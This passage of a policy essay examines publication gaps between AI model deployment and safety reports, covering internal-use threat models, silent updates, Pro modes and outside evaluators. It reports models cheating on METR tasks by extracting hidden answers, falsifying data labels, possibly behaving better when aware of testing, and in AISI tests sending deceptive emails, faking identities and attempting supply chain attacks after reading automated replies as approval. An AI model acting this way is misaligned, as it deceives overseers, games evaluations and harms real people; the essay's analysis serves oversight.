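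Anthropic does not appear to have answered the charge about Mythos Preview. As of 26 May, its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) didn't mention the dispute, though Anthropic did write there that readers' comments had prompted two of the April clarifications. In the same history, Anthropic admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days late under the first version of the policy. It explained that the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Because Anthropic admitted to that delay, its silence about the alleged 12-day delay is weak evidence that it thinks it met the deadline.

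### Why internal use can matter before any release

It may seem odd to start a clock when no customer has the model. But Anthropic considers only internal dangers in the risk update, because it had not made the model generally available. It examines six ways in which a misaligned model could do harm from inside the company:

- doing poor work on safety research in general
- undermining particular safety projects
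- putting hidden weaknesses into code that a later model could exploit
- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying itself out of the company's control
- running inside the company without permission

Several of these could affect people who never use Mythos Preview. If it corrupted the training data for its successor, the harm would reach the public when the successor came out, and the successor's system card might not reveal where the problem started. Staff used Mythos Preview for research, training, security and the safeguards on other models, so it had the opportunity to do most of these things, but it did not have permission to manage access controls.

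Anthropic found no sign that the model had dangerous goals of its own, and thought it was the best aligned model it had released. It also reported making errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but said the same standard of care would be too low for more capable ones. Anthropic also says in the card that it found some of the problems in its safety processes only after staff had been using the model. A 24-hour review could not have found those problems, and nobody outside the company could have read about them for six weeks.

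A developer can't publish everything on the first day of internal use, because some of the evidence comes from that use. In the risk update, Anthropic relied partly on its staff's experience with the model and on automated monitoring of the model's behavior, neither of which would have been in a report written on 24 February.

A public report at that stage has other drawbacks. It reveals that the company has a powerful unreleased model, which is useful to competitors and to anyone who might try to steal it. Most readers could also do little with the results, since they can't decline to use a model they don't have or patch software flaws that the developer hasn't yet disclosed. The people who could act are regulators, outside safety researchers and the company's board, and a private report can reach most of them. California already requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries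 of these risks.

Private reports are harder to check when only the developer's staff can use the model. Customers and researchers can test a model that is on sale and notice if it behaves differently from what the report describes, but an official who receives a reassuring summary of an internal model has almost nothing to compare it with. Eventual publication therefore matters more for internal models, even if publication within days isn't practical.

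### When a model never comes out

If the clock starts at general availability, a developer that cancels a release never has to publish its test results. Its most worrying results could then remain private. Readers would also get too favourable an impression of what labs find in their tests, because the published reports would leave out the models that did worst.

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview without putting the model on general sale, which it had not done with any earlier model. It said that documenting the model was important while it developed the next generation and the safeguards for it. It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. On the narrow reading of "publicly deploy", the public-deployment rule didn't require the risk discussion, so Anthropic may have published most of what readers learned in April by choice.

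Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the test results. If only its own staff and evaluators had access to the model, California's deadline for a public report never applied.

There are arguments for not publishing the test results of an abandoned model. The developer may later fix the model and release it with a proper report, and the earlier results may mislead readers about the new version. A detailed account of what went wrong could also help someone reproduce it. But other labs train their models in similar ways, so if a model fails a test badly enough for its developer to cancel the launch, they should want to know what the test was and whether their own models would pass it. The developer could disclose the test and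 the failure without describing the model in detail.

### Comparing the starting events

The possible starting events differ in who becomes exposed and in what the developer can still take back.

| Starting event | Who becomes exposed | What the developer can still undo | Gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gap for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use begins | The company's staff and systems, and later the users of models it helps build | It can stop using the model, but has to find and check the code and data the model has already produced | Not known | 42 days |
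| Selected partners get access | The partners, and everyone who relies on their software | It can end access, but can't undo what the partners have already done with the model | Not known | More than zero, probably weeks |
| A public preview opens | Anyone who signs up, and the people they might harm | It can withdraw the model with limited disruption | 22 days | No public preview |
| General availability | Many more users, and businesses that build on the model | It can withdraw the model, but at a high cost to customers | Negative, because the card came first | Undefined |

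A developer cannot take back open weights after releasing them, so test results published even a day later are too late to change the decision to release.

Each row of the table involves a different danger, so no single starting event suits every kind of result. Outsiders can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it, whatever the developer calls that stage. For results about weapons, hacking and safeguards, the clock should therefore start when outsiders first get access to use the model for their own purposes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that was the preview. For Mythos Preview, it was the day the first partner got the model, though access was narrower and the partners may have received the results privately.

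The danger that a model will sabotage its developer's work begins with internal use. For test results about sabotage, 24 February is therefore the right starting date for Mythos Preview, and 42 days is a fair measure of how long the public waited. Before finishing the whole system card, Anthropic could have published a few pages in March on the findings it already had from the 24-hour review and on the model's access to internal systems. The remaining results could have followed in April.

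## Does every new version need its own results at launch?

When a model changes only slightly, developers often rely on earlier safety test results, because rerunning every test would take time that evaluators need for larger changes. Those results may not apply to the new version, and readers can't judge whether they do unless the developer explains its reasoning.

Developers have released models without separate results in four ways. They have said a model isn't advanced enough to need a report, sold a tested model run with more computing power per answer, changed a model without changing its name, and published results from an earlier checkpoint instead of the released version.

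### GPT-4.1 and the "frontier" exemption

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family of models without a safety report. It said the models beat some of its existing ones, particularly at programming. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it "is not a frontier model".

OpenAI gave a fuller defence in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quotes Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, who wrote that the model performed as well as GPT-4o on standard safety evaluations, gave users no new ways to interact with it, and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that OpenAI also put some of the model's results on its Safety Evaluations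 Hub, a web page of test scores.

The comparison with o3 is a sensible argument about dangerous capabilities, because if a stronger model falls short of a danger threshold, a weaker one should too. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and OpenAI had built GPT-4.1 to be good at coding, which is closely related to hacking. OpenAI also released o3 and its card two days after GPT-4.1, so the public could not have checked the argument on the day GPT-4.1 launched.

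The comparison is much less useful for safeguards, because a less capable model can be easier to misuse. SplxAI, a red-teaming company, tested GPT-4.1 soon after its release and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass security safeguards and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. This seems to conflict with Heidecke's claim of parity, though the two companies probably used different tests.

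So OpenAI had a fair reason to skip some of the dangerous-capability tests, but not to withhold information about the safeguards. Heidecke's statement shows that it ran standard safety evaluations, and it could have published a page of those results in April.

In California today, a developer would find it harder to excuse a launch without new safety results by saying the model isn't a frontier model. Under SB 53, a model above the computing threshold counts as a frontier model even if its developer sells a better one.

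### Is a "Pro" mode a new model?

Some products give a tested model more computing power for each answer. The model typically makes several attempts at a question in parallel, and software then picks the best one or combines them. The answers may improve even though the weights stay the same.

How much they improve depends on the task. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that the attempts are independent, and that the software always recognises a correct answer. The chance of success with n attempts is then

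1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would solve it 56% of the time with 16 attempts. Real gains are usually smaller, because attempts tend to share the same mistakes and the software can pick a wrong answer. If the question depends on a fact the model never learned, 16 attempts may be no better than one. The gain is hard to know without running the tests.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. Two researchers then argued in a forum post that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work that could contribute to a catastrophe, including biological research and cyberattacks. As far as they knew, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations.

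They came across the issue by accident. They meant to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro instead, which cost them $6,000. Pro did noticeably better, and when they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare with theirs, they found none.

Readers of the post said that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it. The researchers added a correction and acknowledged that others had already made the same complaint about o3-pro and GPT-5's Pro mode. The researchers kept their recommendation that a small outside team should test such releases quickly. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing filters would apply to it.

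The correction considerably weakens the original claim. If Pro uses the same weights, the Thinking results are relevant evidence about it, and "without any safety evaluations" is too strong. OpenAI had used this reasoning before. When it released o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 card because both used the same underlying model. In the GPT-5 card, it called the Thinking model's results "strong proxies" for the Pro mode and said it had therefore not repeated the evaluations.

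There is a good argument for this approach. Anyone with access to the Thinking model can ask it the same question many times and have a model choose the best reply, so a thorough safety test of Thinking should already allow for that. The imitation would be imperfect, since OpenAI doesn't show customers the full reasoning behind each attempt. The argument also holds only if OpenAI tested the Thinking model with repeated attempts, which readers can't assume.

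OpenAI made an exception for biology in the GPT-5 card. GPT-5 Thinking was near the "High" threshold, and OpenAI acknowledged that parallel computing could raise some scores further, so it also ran its biology evaluations on the Pro mode. A few extra points don't change the rating of a model far below a threshold, but they might change the rating of one just below it. In that case, the Thinking results aren't enough to determine the Pro mode's rating.

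OpenAI could reasonably have applied the same rule to GPT-5.4 Pro and decided it needed no new tests. For example, if the Thinking model was already above "High" and well below "Critical", Pro would probably have had the same rating and needed the same safeguards. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered the question.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made this objection about o3-pro. He argued that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He also said that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had better uses for the time, it should have said so. OpenAI could have done this in a paragraph, which would have committed it to a reason that others could check later.

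### What Meta found when it tested a mode separately

Meta published a separate report for Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, which uses up to 16 agents to work on one question. According to 9to5Mac's *So long, Llama* (2026), Meta presented the mode as a competitor to Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's Pro models. The capability results in the original Muse Spark report came from the ordinary Thinking mode, so they didn't directly cover Contemplating mode.

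TestingCatalog's *Meta started rolling out Contemplating mode for Meta AI* (2026) includes a post from 12 April in which a user explains how to switch the mode on, so the first users had it at least 52 days before Meta published its report on 3 June. In the report's summary, Meta presents the results and concludes "We therefore release Muse Spark Contemplating within Meta AI", as if the release were still to come. Meta also calls the tests pre-deployment evaluations. Either Meta had the results for about seven weeks before it published them, or it finished some of the tests after the first users had the mode.

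Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is still useful evidence on whether ordinary results are good proxies, because it compares the two modes. Meta reran only the tests it thought extra reasoning might affect. A higher score means more capability in the first four rows and safer behaviour in the last three.

| Test | What it covers | Muse Spark | Contemplating |
|---|---|---|---|
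| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens | 55.7 | 60.9 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting molecular biology | 54.4 | 52.0 |
| ProtocolQA | Questions about laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 93.7 |
| BioTIER | Refusing dangerous biology requests | 98.0 | 95.4 |
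| Chemical agents | Refusing requests about chemical agents | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | 89.1 | 82.5 |

On capabilities, the ordinary results were fairly good proxies. The largest gain was 6.4 points, on ProtocolQA, and one score fell. The virology score rose by 2.2 points, whereas sixteen independent attempts with a perfect judge would have raised it from about 50% to almost 100%.

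The results on safeguards are less reassuring. On BioTIER, the share of dangerous requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 2.0% to 4.6%. Some of the increase may be noise. Meta's two reports also give different BioTIER scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.2 in April and 61.5 in June, which could reflect chance, a change in Meta's scoring, or a change Google made to Gemini between the tests. The 6.6-point fall on MASK is harder to dismiss, since the three competitors' MASK scores each changed by no more than a point between the reports. Meta considered the model's honesty acceptable but said that it "warrants monitoring".

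There was reason to run the separate tests even though they didn't change Meta's decision. Nobody knew in advance that they wouldn't, and a reader who relied on the earlier scores would have overestimated the mode's honesty.

Meta did not rerun its tests of the model as a hacking agent. It pointed out that users could reach the mode only through a chat window, without the tools that such attacks need, and that it had already tested Muse Spark with those tools and found the risk below "high". It also judged that the mode would add little to the model's hacking ability "for a given token budget", meaning for the same amount of generated text. That last argument is weak because Meta designed the mode to use more computing power on each question. The lack of tools is a better reason, but only while Meta keeps them out of the mode.

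Meta handled a later mode more carefully. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, dated 2 September 2026, it announced that it was releasing the model with the reasoning modes users already had, but holding back a new one, "max reasoning", until it could "finish additional safety testing". Most customers could start using the update without waiting for tests of a mode they might never need. Meta didn't say in the announcement when it would publish the test results.

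### Updates under an unchanged name

A Pro mode has its own name, but a developer can also retrain a model, change its filters or rewrite its standing instructions without changing its name. Readers may then find a system card with the right name and not realise that the results are for an older version.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect a silent update, which it defines as a change that materially affects what users experience, without public disclosure linking it to a named version and a date. The model's weights don't have to change, so an undisclosed change to a safety filter counts.

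They scored nine developers that offer their models through an API and seven hosts, which run other developers' models for customers. The developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater answered 29 questions using public documents and ordinary API access, plus archived pages where the current ones weren't enough. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

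| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Give models dated or numbered identifiers in the API | 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 |
| Publish safety test scores | 7 |
| Document an identifier that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 |
| Name the exact version tested in the safety report | 1, in part |
| Let outsiders confirm that the version in use is the one tested | 0 |

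Most of these companies publish safety results, but outsiders can't connect the results to the version customers are using. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection "binding". To bind results to a version, the developer's safety report has to include an identifier that customers can request through the API and that always leads to the same version. An outsider should also be able to start with a reply from the API and find the report that applies to it.

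OpenAI's GPT-5 card is long, but it doesn't specify which dated version of the model produced the scores. OpenAI uses the product-line names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" in the card, although customers can request a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", from the API. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" is a more extreme case because customers could use that one name for nineteen months while DeepSeek moved it through ten documented releases.

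It is technically possible to tie test results to a specific version of a model. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a tester who records the hash can later check that the files are identical. A large developer would have more to record, because its filters and the instructions it gives the model also affect the answers.

These counts measure disclosure, not how often developers make silent updates or whether any of those updates made a model more dangerous. Abraham and Bucknall state that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. The counts also depend on the rater's judgement, especially for a strict criterion like the last one in the table. But zero out of nine is a clear result, and Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples before they accepted it.

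### Would a report have caught the GPT-4o fault?

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The product was still called GPT-4o, and its system card dated from August 2024.

A new report at launch probably wouldn't have revealed the model's flattery. OpenAI said afterwards that its checks before deployment had not included a specific test for it, so a report would have contained ordinary-looking scores on other tests. An expert reader might have noticed the missing test, but users noticed the flattery within days.

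Publishing a report can't make up for a test the developer didn't run. A short notice of what OpenAI had changed, and when, might have been more useful than a long report, since users could have connected the odd behaviour with the update sooner. Users noticed the fault anyway because it was obvious in ordinary conversation. Few would have noticed if the update had made the model slightly more helpful to someone growing a virus, so published tests matter much more for faults like that.

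By that autumn OpenAI was testing for some related problems. Its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), dated 12 November, is a short supplement to the GPT-5 card. In it, OpenAI reports new baseline safety scores for both models and says it has expanded its routine tests before deployment to cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT and conversations with users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards, which were largely the same. This is a sensible format for an update, because readers get scores for the new versions without a second full-length card.

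### Results from an earlier checkpoint

A report can come out on launch day and still describe a different version of the model. In December 2024, critics complained that OpenAI's safety report for o1, an early reasoning model, gave results for a version other than the one customers received. Such a report has a publication gap of zero when measured by dates alone.

A developer may test an earlier checkpoint simply because the longest tests take weeks. If it keeps improving the model in the meantime, the results will be for a version it no longer plans to sell. It could stop all changes until the tests finish, but then it would have to leave known faults unfixed.

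One way around this is to test several checkpoints and report the most worrying result. Anthropic does this for some dangerous capabilities, and includes versions without safeguards. Anthropic says in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released version. But Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit for naming the version tested, because some of the scores are the highest from several internal versions.

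The highest score from any checkpoint may be the better one for a reader worried about catastrophe, because if even the most capable checkpoint falls below a threshold, the released model probably does too. But that score is a poor guide for a customer who wants to know how the product behaves. Refusal rates and honesty can get worse in the last weeks of training, so the developer should measure them on the version it releases. These are also relatively quick to test.

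### How to judge a new version

A reader who learns of a new version can first ask which parts have changed.

| What changed | What the old results may miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Almost anything, including abilities, refusals and honesty | GPT-4.1, the GPT-4o update |
| Computing power per answer | Better results on hard problems, and sometimes different refusals | GPT-5.4 Pro, Muse Spark's Contemplating mode |
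| The tools | Whether the model can carry out a harmful plan, and whether hidden instructions can hijack it | Muse Spark, if Meta let users connect outside tools |
| The safeguards | How often a harmful request succeeds | GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure, which adds its own content filter by default |

Whether a new version needs its own results at launch also depends on whether the change could move a result across a risk threshold. Suppose a developer treats a score of 60 on a biology test as dangerous, and a new mode usually adds up to 7 points. If the base model scored 40, the old result is good enough, but if it scored 56, the developer should run the test again and publish the result by launch.

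Real thresholds are seldom this simple. Developers usually combine many tests with expert judgement, and a reader may not know how close the model came to the threshold. The developer does know, so when it decides that the old results still apply, it should explain why. It can do this in a dated note that names the new version and the report it is relying on. Such a note would take an afternoon to write and would have answered most of the complaints about GPT-5.4 Pro.

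The same question applies to safeguards. A model like Muse Spark, whose low risk rating depends on its safeguards, could become unsafe if its filter were weakened, even if its knowledge of biology stayed the same.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would leave less of this judgement to the developer. A large change in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller but measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as a filter, a tool or the computing budget would require a log entry within a fixed time. They argue that terms like "material change" give too little guidance without measurable thresholds, and SB 53's undefined "substantially modified" has the same weakness. They also warn that developers could tune their models to the fixed set of test questions and let behaviour drift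 elsewhere.

Small updates can also add up. If a developer makes five changes that each add 2 points to the biology score, none of them looks important, but together they would raise a model's score from 52 to 62, past the invented threshold of 60. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, however many releases ago that was.

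## When do outside evaluators publish?

Outside evaluators often test a model before its release but publish their reports afterwards. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report 25 days after a rollout began, but METR published one 13 days before a model's public release. The developer decides most of what happens before publication, including which version of the model the evaluator gets and for how long. It may also summarise the findings in its system card, so readers can learn part of a result weeks before the evaluator's report comes out.

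### How an outside evaluation runs

The developer and the evaluator first agree on access and confidentiality. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about it, according to METR (2026). METR could publish anything based only on information that was public by then, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

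METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". That warning is fair, because the public could not easily learn of a conclusion that a developer had blocked.

The developer then supplies the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual restrictions) and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company.

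Other evaluators have had less access. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and had fast access with visible reasoning for only two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved well because it knew it was being tested. At one reasoning setting, it showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

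In its *Incident Report*, AISI explains that it tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Filters would hide what a model can do. The results therefore describe what someone might do with the model after getting past its filters, and an ordinary customer would be able to do much less with it.

Permissive tests can be dangerous. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in AISI's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations. The models sent deceptive emails and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI has since promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. Better isolation is clearly necessary, but it adds setup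 work for evaluators who have the model for only a few days.

Finally, the evaluator writes a draft, the developer reviews it if the agreement allows, and the evaluator publishes.

| Step | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Both sides, though the developer can refuse access | METR's non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI |
| Version of the model | The developer | Apollo got a near-final Astra |
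| Days allowed | Mostly the developer, which also sets the launch date | Apollo's three days |
| Safeguards on or off | The evaluator asks, and the developer has to provide a suitable version | AISI tested Astra without its cyber classifiers |
| Choice of tests | The evaluator | AISI designed a new test for Astra |
| Review of the draft | The developer, within the agreement | OpenAI approved METR's post |
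| Publication date | The evaluator, once any review is over | AISI's Astra report came out 25 days after the rollout began |
| Summary in the system card | The developer | OpenAI summarised AISI's and Apollo's findings on launch day |

### The government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and its British counterpart, AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their joint reports afterwards. Both reports have "pre-deployment evaluation" in the title. Anthropic released its model on 22 October 2024, and AISI dates the report on it to 19 November, 28 days later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and AISI dates that report to 18 December, 13 days later.

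AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Neither institute appears to publish standard terms for how long a developer may review a draft or how soon after launch the results should come out.

In July 2026 the institutes published a preliminary assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. Evaluators don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, and they don't have to show the developer a draft. But unless the developer gives them early access, they can't start until the weights are public.

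Governments can act on results that the public hasn't seen. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before launch, then began with a limited preview at the government's request.

### The evaluators' own reports compared

The gaps below run to the evaluator's own report and ignore any earlier summary in a system card.

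| Model | Evaluator | Release event | Evaluator's report | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | UK and US institutes | Release, 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| o1 | UK and US institutes | Release, 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | By 19 April 2026 | 12 at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 |
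| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Partner preview, 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Public release, 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Start of rollout, 3 September 2026 | By 6 September 2026 | 3 at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Start of rollout, 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Release, 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 |
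| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Release, 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 |

METR published its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before the general public got the model on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* (2026). However, a small group of partners got the model on the same day METR published the post.

The post gave no reliable measurement of the model's main capability. METR wanted to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

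The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

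Another month might not have helped much, since METR's tasks were part of the problem. It was still useful for readers to learn on 26 June that Sol cheats often and that its scores on other coding tests deserve some suspicion.

METR took longer with Mythos Preview, testing an early version in March and adding the result to its public chart on 8 May. It estimated the time horizon at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is about the most its tasks can measure. A chart entry takes much less writing than a full report, so writing time probably doesn't explain the delay. METR may have been waiting for permission or giving priority to other work.

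AISI published faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* covered its report in the week after the announcement, so the report came out by 19 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". Anthropic had already made dramatic claims about the software flaws Mythos Preview could find, so readers had reason to want a second opinion quickly.

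AISI can also run the same tests on models from different companies, which makes its results easier to compare than those in the developers' own cards. In its report on GPT-5.5, which Digital Today dates to 30 April, AISI found that the model succeeded on 71.4% of the institute's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos.

Some evaluators publish at or near launch. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's Opus 5.5 report to the day of the model's release. Irregular published its own report on Astra within three days of the rollout. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved substantially on Irregular's easy, medium and hard hacking challenges but solved none of the "Elite" ones.

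### Had OpenAI already disclosed the Astra finding?

AISI's September report concerns supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. After the incidents in July, AISI tested whether Astra would attempt such an attack without being asked. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computer systems' replies, so Astra couldn't reach any real network.

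According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

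A customer's chance of seeing this behaviour is probably far lower than 29.2%. AISI tested a pre-release version, with the cyber classifiers off, on tasks designed to elicit the behaviour. Astra may also have attacked because it detected that the targets weren't real, and AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of its results.

OpenAI had already disclosed most of the finding in its system card, published on 3 September. The card describes the test, the fake identities and the requests for permission, and includes AISI's doubts about the simulation. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* discussed the attacks a day later. The publication gap is therefore zero for the basic finding and 25 days for AISI's own account.

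But OpenAI gives a different rate in the card. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12.0%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when AISI explicitly ruled it out. The 12.0% and 29.2% figures may come from different versions of the test or count different things. OpenAI also notes that AISI was still running follow-up experiments, so the later figure may reflect more work.

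The bigger omission is that OpenAI's summary of AISI's test gives no rates for the older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra did more than four times as badly as Sol on that test. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, citing a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

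Both results can be right, because a model may behave better on ordinary coding and worse on a hard hacking task where it appears to have internet access. But on launch day readers could see OpenAI's favourable comparison but not AISI's unfavourable one. AISI may not have finished testing the older models by then, in which case OpenAI could not have included that comparison.

A summary in a developer's card, even an honest one, is usually weaker than the full report because the developer chooses which findings to include and what to put next to them. OpenAI's summary is fairly candid, and most readers would have understood that something was wrong, but they needed AISI's own report to learn that the behaviour had become more common with each of the last three models.

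### A report that asked defenders to act

On 1 December AISI published results from a harder test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

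AISI again tested without safeguards. No security staff watched the network, some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened company, but urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

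OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra 14 days earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version. The Prime Minister saw the findings before the public did.

If AISI had the main result by 17 November, it could have issued the advice to defenders on launch day and published the technical report later. The advice was to disconnect what doesn't need the internet, take old systems offline and rehearse for an attack, none of which depended on the technical details. However, two weeks isn't long for a careful report, and OpenAI says it released the model with stricter protections against risky cyber requests.

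The result for the older Astra came out 89 days after the rollout began. AISI may not have finished building the test, Zero Energy, by September, in which case it couldn't have published a result at launch.

### What may embedded evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this arrangement. Testing the final checkpoint shortly before launch could not have caught July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and evaluators can't test those through an API.

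Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

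METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team's six members got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

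The right to publish depends on which of three levels an evaluator is at:

- At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval.
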